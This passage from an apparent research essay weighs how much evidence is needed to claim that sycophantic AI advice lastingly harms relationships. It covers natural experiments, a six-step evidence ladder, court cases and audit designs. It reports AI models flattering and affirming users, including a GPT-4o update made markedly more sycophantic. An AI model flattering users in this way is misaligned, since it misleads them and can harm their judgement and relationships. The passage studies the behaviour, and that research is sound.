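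Natural experiments can also contradict survey findings. Adrian Chadi and Manuel Hoffmann, in *Television, Health, and Happiness* (2026), used the fact that only some areas of West Germany could receive commercial television by aerial. They found that watching more television did not damage health and increased life satisfaction. They attribute the negative associations in earlier research to the kind of people who watch a lot of television.

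### What could serve for AI

ChatGPT became available in most countries on the same day in November 2022, so there was no staggered rollout like Facebook's across colleges. Researchers have instead studied interruptions in access, mostly to learn about work. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT there for about four weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting around the block increased.

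That quick recovery suggests a problem with using bans to study loneliness. People who depend most on a chatbot will be the first to find a way around a ban, so the comparison may miss the effect on them. Outages are harder to evade, but they last only hours. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao used them in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* and found that share trading declined while ChatGPT was down. Researchers with access to phone records could likewise check whether people call their friends more during an evening outage. They would learn whether chatbots replace calls that evening, but not how replacing calls for years affects a friendship.

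Changes to a model offer a more direct way to study the effects of flattery. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic, and it began withdrawing it three days later. A daily survey already under way could have compared changes in ChatGPT users' quarrels with changes among users of other chatbots. A panel that asks about the past four months would almost certainly miss the effect of such a short exposure.

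*Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (Julian De Freitas and colleagues, 2024) examines how users reacted when the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play from its chatbots in early 2023. Many reacted as if they had lost a partner. Their distress is evidence of attachment, but it doesn't show whether the months with the chatbot had done them good or harm. Losing a chatbot also can't restore friendships that a user neglected in the meantime, so its effect isn't simply the reverse of the effect of having had one.

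No natural experiment seems to have tested yet whether AI advice changes how people treat each other. Staged releases offer the best opportunity, since companies often give a new version or feature to some users weeks before others. If paying customers get it first, researchers have to assume that the lives of paying and non-paying users would have changed in parallel without it. A company could avoid that assumption by choosing at random who gets it first. It could then survey both groups, and with permission their partners or friends, just before the second group gets access.

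## How much evidence a claim of lasting harm needs

The amount of evidence needed to support a warning about AI advice depends on the effect being claimed, which can range from a change in people's answers minutes after a chat to friendships lost over several years.

No scientific body has adopted the standard proposed here, and nobody has tested whether it leads to better decisions. It ranks six claims about AI advice from weakest to strongest. For each claim, the table gives the least demanding study design that could support it and a result that would count against it.

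| Claim | Least design that supports it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The advice changes people's answers at once | A preregistered single-session experiment with a realistic comparator | The groups answer alike |
| 2. It changes behaviour | A randomised experiment in which a record or another person confirms a real act | Ratings differ but acts do not |
| 3. The change lasts | A follow-up of the same randomised groups at the time when people normally act | The gap has closed by then |
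| 4. It survives or grows with repetition | A repeated-exposure trial that also randomises the number of sessions | Later sessions have little effect, and the total shrinks |
| 5. It occurs in people who choose the tool | A trial that asks for preferences before assigning people, or that randomly changes the tool of existing users | Only people who would have avoided the tool respond |
| 6. They end worse off than with what they would otherwise have done | Months of randomised withdrawal or delayed access, or a strong natural experiment | Users without the tool fare no better |

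All six rows must concern the same outcome, so evidence that chatbots make people lonelier can't fill a gap in the evidence about apologies. A null result counts against a claim only if its interval excludes the smallest effect of interest.

In the third row, "lasts" means until people act, which may be only an hour.

Panel surveys do not appear in the middle column because stable traits and long bad spells can produce the same coefficients as a real effect. The surveys can still show which harms are worth testing in a trial, and whether a trial's result fits what happens over years.

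Researchers don't have to establish the claims in order. Fréget and colleagues compared a month of assigned AI conversations with ordinary life without first measuring what one conversation does. A trial like that can reveal harm directly, but it would not show a developer which feature of the chatbot to change.

When the evidence covers only the early rows, the rest of the argument depends on judgement, and the conclusion can be unlikely even if each step is likely. Suppose someone is certain of the immediate effect and gives each of the five further claims a 70% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are true is $0.7^5$, or about 17%. Even at 90% per claim, it is about 59%.

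### What the proposal draws on

*The environment and disease*, a 1965 lecture by the medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill, considers when doctors may conclude that something in the environment causes a disease. It offers nine viewpoints from which to examine an association: its strength, its consistency across studies, its specificity, the order of events, whether more exposure brings more disease, plausibility, coherence with other knowledge, experiment, and analogy. Lucas and McMichael, in *Association or causation*, recall that one of Hill's closest colleagues called the list an "aid to thought", a more modest role than the checklist it has often become.

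The proposal's main requirement comes from the question Hill called decisive, which is whether changing the exposure changes how often the harm occurs. In every design in the table, therefore, researchers or outside events change what people use.

Some of the nine viewpoints help less here than they did with smoking. Hill could cite heavy smokers dying of lung cancer at 20 to 30 times the rate of non-smokers, a gap too large for most hidden differences to explain. A $d$ of 0.2 can easily result from modest selection. A link between heavier use and worse outcomes is also weak evidence of harm, because lonely people may use chatbots more. The absence of a steady gradient would not rule out harm either, since Kirk and colleagues found that attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth.

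Medicine now has a more formal system called GRADE, which the World Health Organization and many other bodies use to write guidelines. Panels rate their certainty in an estimated effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Panels may then lower the rating for bias, inconsistent results, imprecision, likely publication bias or "indirectness", which means that the people, treatment, comparator or outcome studied differ from those in question. They can also raise it for reasons such as a very large effect.

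Study 3 of Cheng and colleagues is indirect evidence about habitual use in all four respects. A GRADE panel would probably, and rightly, rate its certainty low or very low, but a single rating doesn't show which study to run next. The six claims are meant to show what evidence is missing. Like GRADE, the proposal separates the certainty of the evidence from the strength of a recommendation, because a panel can sensibly recommend a precaution that imposes little burden even when the evidence is weak.

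Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From social media to artificial intelligence*, reviewed research on technology and young people's mental health to learn what studies of AI should do differently. They argue that unsolved methodological problems led to a misunderstanding of the harms of social media. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers advocate for comprehensive framework to study AI's impact* lists inconsistent findings and a lack of longitudinal, causal studies among those problems. It adds that people often treat social media as an isolated cause of poor mental health and ignore the many ways young people use it.

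Mansfield and colleagues want researchers to use causal designs, choose the exposures and outcomes that matter most, and not assume from the start that AI is a problem. The proposal applies the last point by holding a company's claim of lasting benefit to the same standard of evidence as a claim of lasting harm, since one pleasant chat doesn't prove either. The proposal is narrower than their programme because it grades single claims and does not try to organise a research field.

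The closest model is *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for trials of how AI affects people. It includes a template for reporting results, with blanks for the population, AI condition, effect size and interval, outcome, comparator and study period. According to the guidelines, even a well-run trial does not justify concluding that an effect "will persist beyond the study period", and some harms may appear only after sustained use or once people lose the tool.

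These guidelines cover only randomised trials, whereas the proposal's final claim may need a natural experiment, because nobody can assign people to years of use. The guidelines also recommend a threshold of $p < 0.005$ for new causal claims, with some exceptions, in place of the usual 0.05. The proposal sets no single threshold, because a stricter one prevents false alarms but makes real harms easier to miss.

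Suppose that 10 of 100 suspected effects are real, and that each study has an 80% chance of detecting a real one at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. On average, researchers would find eight real effects and four or five false ones. With a threshold of 0.005 and the same number of participants, they would find five real effects and fewer than one false one. The stricter threshold is better when the results will be used to justify a ban, but when researchers are deciding which harms to study further, missing three more real effects is worse than following up about four false ones.

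The guidelines also suggest planning for a $d$ of 0.3 to 0.4 when no earlier estimates exist. A trial planned for 0.3 at the stricter threshold would have about 300 people in each group. It would have only about a 35% chance of detecting a $d$ of 0.2, the size of the loss of social satisfaction in the sycophancy trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. Nobody has tested whether following the guidelines improves research, a limitation noted in the framework.

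### How courts and psychologists handled weak evidence

#### Violent games in the Supreme Court

A 2005 California law banned the sale or rental of certain violent video games to minors. Companies sued before the state could enforce it, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down 7–2 in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, treated video games as protected speech, so California had to show that the restriction was necessary to solve an actual problem.

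California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to minors, but argued that legislators could predict one from competing psychological studies. Scalia answered that the state bore the risk of uncertainty, so "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

Scalia objected mainly to what the studies measured and when they measured it. His opinion held that the studies at best linked violent entertainment to "minuscule real-world effects", such as children making louder noises in the few minutes after a game. One study had found that children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". Craig Anderson, whose research the state mainly relied on, had testified in a similar case that the effects of violent games were about as large as those of television violence. He had also acknowledged finding the same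 effects with Bugs Bunny cartoons and a picture of a gun.

On the proposed scale, California had evidence of immediate changes in answers and laboratory behaviour, but used it to justify a ban that assumed lasting harm. The opinion was less fair in repeating a lower court's remark that nearly all the research was correlational, because many laboratory studies had assigned the games at random. Those studies were weak because they measured minor acts within minutes.

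Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, agreed that the law was invalid because its terms were too vague, but thought the majority was too sure of itself. Alito wrote that new technology may have important effects on society "that will become apparent only with time". Scalia replied in a footnote that violent games might present a problem. The decision therefore found that the state had not proved enough to restrict speech, not that the games were harmless.

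#### The American Psychological Association

The American Psychological Association (APA) did not have to meet any such burden of proof when it called for less violence in games marketed to children in August 2005 (RetailWire, *20 Years of Data Shows Impact of Video Games on Kids*, 2005). Ten years later, its task force linked violent games to aggression but found insufficient evidence to extend the link to criminal violence or delinquency (APA, *Review confirms link between violent video games and aggression*, 2015).

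The American Psychological Association (APA) reviewed its resolution on violent video games in 2020 because journalists and policymakers had cited it as evidence that games cause violence, including mass shootings, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *APA reaffirms stance on video games and violent behaviour*. The APA still affirmed a "small, reliable association" between violent games and outcomes such as yelling and pushing, as quoted in Stevivor's *No link between violent behaviour and games, psychologists say*, but it called attributing violence to games scientifically unsound.

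Neither side was satisfied. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Violent Video Games and Aggression*, Christopher Ferguson and two colleagues re-analysed the evidence in 2020 and concluded that it had been too weak even for the 2015 position. From the other side, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why We Need to Return to the Question of the Effects* (2024) argued that the 2020 statement was reasonable when read carefully but confused the public. People can easily mistake a lack of evidence that games cause violence for evidence that games do no harm.

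The word "aggression" caused much of the confusion, because it covers a blast of noise, a shove in a playground and, to many readers, a shooting. The News Media, Public Education and Public Policy Committee of the APA's own media psychology division separated these outcomes. It considered the effect on minor aggression in the laboratory open to reasonable debate, but recommended advising officials and journalists not to blame games for acts of violence. "Dependence" could cause similar confusion in research on AI, since it can mean that people rate themselves as more likely to come back or that they are unable to stop.

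#### Social media and chatbot lawsuits

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The verdict was worth $6 million (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). The judge refused to overturn it in June, and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

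A civil jury in California decides whether a company's conduct was, more likely than not, a substantial factor in one person's injury. Social media may have badly harmed the young woman in this case even if its average effect is close to zero, and an average harm across millions of users would not prove that it harmed her. The verdict therefore can't settle the dispute between Orben, Twenge and their colleagues over what social media does to adolescents in general.

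The largest case ended without a verdict when Meta agreed in August to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). At the start of the trial, a lawyer for the states told the jury that Meta hid what it knew about harm to mental health (Law360, *'Profits Won'*). Concealment is a different charge from causing harm, since a company can hide worrying findings that later research fails to confirm. Other cases also ended before a jury could weigh the science, including one that a Florida teenager dropped days before trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled (Constantin, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*, 2026).

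Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that the March verdicts rest on a premise that experts keep calling wrong. It also objects that lawyers got around the law shielding platforms from liability for other people's posts by relabelling editorial decisions about those posts as product design defects.

In another trial, in Tennessee, a Meta safety executive testified that she could not "rule out" addiction to Instagram but saw no evidence of anything beyond "problematic use" (Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*). Her answer favours Meta if critics must prove harm, but not if the company must prove safety.

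Courts have so far tested the scientific evidence even less in chatbot cases. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked for months with chatbots on the Character.AI app. A federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. At that stage judges assume a plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the mother did not yet have to prove that the chatbots caused his death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

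The judge also declined to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is protected speech. If higher courts decide that it is, a law limiting how agreeable chatbots may be could face the test that California failed in 2011.

### Acting before the long studies end

Those who favour early action argue that waiting can also harm people, because if flattering advice does harm, the harm spreads while researchers recruit participants. Companies have little reason to solve the problem themselves because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, users prefer models that flatter them. Models also change faster than researchers can study them. The model in the sycophancy trial by Ibrahim and colleagues was already over a year old, and a two-year trial would probably end after people had stopped using the model it tested. Karen Mansfield warns in the University of Oxford's announcement that AI policy will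 otherwise lag behind, as social media policy did.

Those who favour waiting reply that false alarms also do harm. Sandra Shullman, the APA's president in 2020, said that blaming violence on video games draws attention away from better predictors, such as a history of violence (Stevivor). Likewise, a parent who worries about a chatbot may overlook bullying at school, and someone with no one else to ask may give up a useful source of advice. Alarms are also hard to take back. The APA warned against misusing its second resolution on games 15 years after it adopted the first, and people still argue about what it meant.

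How quickly AI models change supports both sides, because it makes long studies less useful but also means that a rule written for last year's models may be pointless or harmful next year. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying a feature that carries over between models, such as the degree of flattery, and then measuring it in newer models.

The two sides are often talking about different actions. Suppose an action costs $C$ per month and prevents harm worth $H$ per month if the suspected harm is real, which has probability $p$. If no better evidence is coming, acting is worthwhile when

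$$pH > C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C}{H}.$$

If $H$ is four times $C$, a 25% chance of real harm is enough.

Now suppose that a study will settle the question in six months. If people can cancel the action once they know the answer, the threshold for starting today is still 25%. But if the action will stay in force for five years whatever the study finds, acting today is better than waiting only when

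$$60\,(4p - 1) > 54 \times 3p,$$

which requires $p$ to be above 77%. The left side is the net benefit of 60 months of action, measured in units of $C$. The right side is the benefit of waiting six months and then acting for 54 only if the harm is real. The costs and the harm are the same in both cases, so the higher threshold comes entirely from being unable to reverse the decision.

In this calculation, the argument for waiting depends on someone running the study. If nobody is, delay brings no new information, and the threshold for the irreversible action falls back to 25%. People who ask for better evidence before acting should be able to name the study that will supply it, or help pay for one.

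### Matching the evidence to the action

Hill ended his 1965 lecture with a similar rule. Slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, since little would be lost if the suspicion proved wrong. Replacing a suspect oil in a workplace would take fair evidence, and making people give up cigarettes or foods they enjoy would take very strong evidence. The table applies this rule to flattering AI.

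| Action | Cost if the suspicion is wrong | Ease of reversal | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring and publishing how often a model affirms users | Low | Easy | Frequent unwarranted affirmation and an immediate effect on answers |
| Making a chatbot less flattering by default | Low to moderate, as some users lose comfort they value | Easy, with the next version | An immediate effect compared with a neutral chatbot |
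| Fining companies whose models exceed a limit | Moderate | Slow | A lasting effect on behaviour that repetition does not cancel |
| Barring teenagers from using chatbots for personal advice | High for those with nobody else to ask | Slow, and nobody can give back the lost advice | Harm to people who choose the tool, compared with what they would otherwise do |
| Telling the public that chatbots ruin relationships | Moderate | Very hard | The same as for a ban |

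These grades suit harms that are modest for each person. When the possible harm is death, $H$ is so large that a much smaller probability justifies acting. A company shouldn't wait for a repeated-exposure trial before changing how its chatbot responds to someone who is planning suicide.

#### Audits before release

Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require "predeployment behavioral audits" of how sycophantic a model is and how likely it is to reinforce harmful self-views. To measure sycophancy, an auditor only has to give the model a set of prompts and classify its replies. With 2,000 forum posts, the margin of error for the share of writers a model sides with is about two percentage points, which is small enough to detect a rise from 51% to 56% between versions.

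Nobody has shown lasting harm, but the existing evidence is strong enough to justify an audit whose only consequence is publication, because such an audit costs little, regulators can drop it, and its results would help researchers interpret later trials.

An audit that can block a release needs more evidence. The regulator would have to choose a maximum rate of affirmation, and no study links any particular rate to damaged relationships. The metric would also have to change, because every writer in the set of 2,000 posts had lost the readers' vote, so a model that condemned everyone would score a perfect 0%. Companies under pressure to pass could end up selling a chatbot that criticises people who did nothing wrong. Auditors could prevent this by adding posts whose writers had won the vote and penalising mistakes in both directions.

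Testing whether a model reinforces harmful self-views requires human participants. An auditor could randomly assign people to the new or old version of the model and ask them the questions from study 3. With about 430 people in each group, this would be a reasonable safety check, but it would measure only their immediate answers.

Cheng and colleagues also want accountability frameworks to recognise sycophancy as a "distinct and currently unregulated category of harm". This goes further than the call for audits, because it treats the harm as established. Their results justify requiring companies to measure sycophancy as a risk, but penalties for the harm itself should wait for evidence about behaviour.

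### Whether flattery makes habitual users worse at repairing relationships

The claim that "sycophantic AI makes habitual users worse at repairing relationships" is ambiguous. It could mean that these users try less often, or that their attempts go badly, perhaps because they have lost practice at seeing the other person's side. Study 3 measured willingness to try, but no experiment has tested whether flattery makes people's apologies less successful.

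| Claim about repairing relationships | Best evidence so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery changes answers at once | Study 3 of Cheng and colleagues | Supported against a disapproving chatbot, open against a neutral one |
| It changes behaviour | Fewer apologies in letters to imaginary people | Suggestive |
| The change lasts | No follow-up | Untested |
| It survives or grows with repetition | Ibrahim and colleagues ran 12 sessions but did not measure repair | Untested |
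| It occurs in people who choose flattering AI | A non-significant hint that people who like AI respond more | Untested |
| They end worse off than they otherwise would | None for this outcome | Untested |

The evidence does support a claim that follows the template in the trial guidelines. Among US adults who could recall a suitable quarrel, being assigned to one conversation with an affirming chatbot rather than a disapproving one lowered stated willingness to repair the relationship, measured within minutes, by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale (0.22 to 0.75). This claim is much less quotable than the original, and it does not cover habitual users.

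The longer trials' results on loneliness and satisfaction with social contact make the full claim somewhat more plausible, because people who feel lonelier or less satisfied may also repair fewer quarrels. But such people may instead try harder to make up with the friends they have, so these results can't replace a count of apologies.

One trial could test most of the missing steps. Researchers would randomly assign people who already consult a chatbot about their relationships to use a flattering version, a neutral version or no chatbot for three months. After each quarrel, they would ask the other person whether the participant had apologized.

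Suppose that half of all quarrels normally end in an apology, that each person has three quarrels during the trial, and that the outcomes of one person's quarrels are moderately correlated (0.3). The trial would then need about 830 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting five fewer apologies per hundred quarrels. If flattery had no effect, the trial would have about the same chance of ruling out a fall that large. The total of about 2,500 people is only slightly more than the number who signed up for the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. Persuading people to let a researcher contact someone they have just quarrelled with would be harder than recruiting enough of them.
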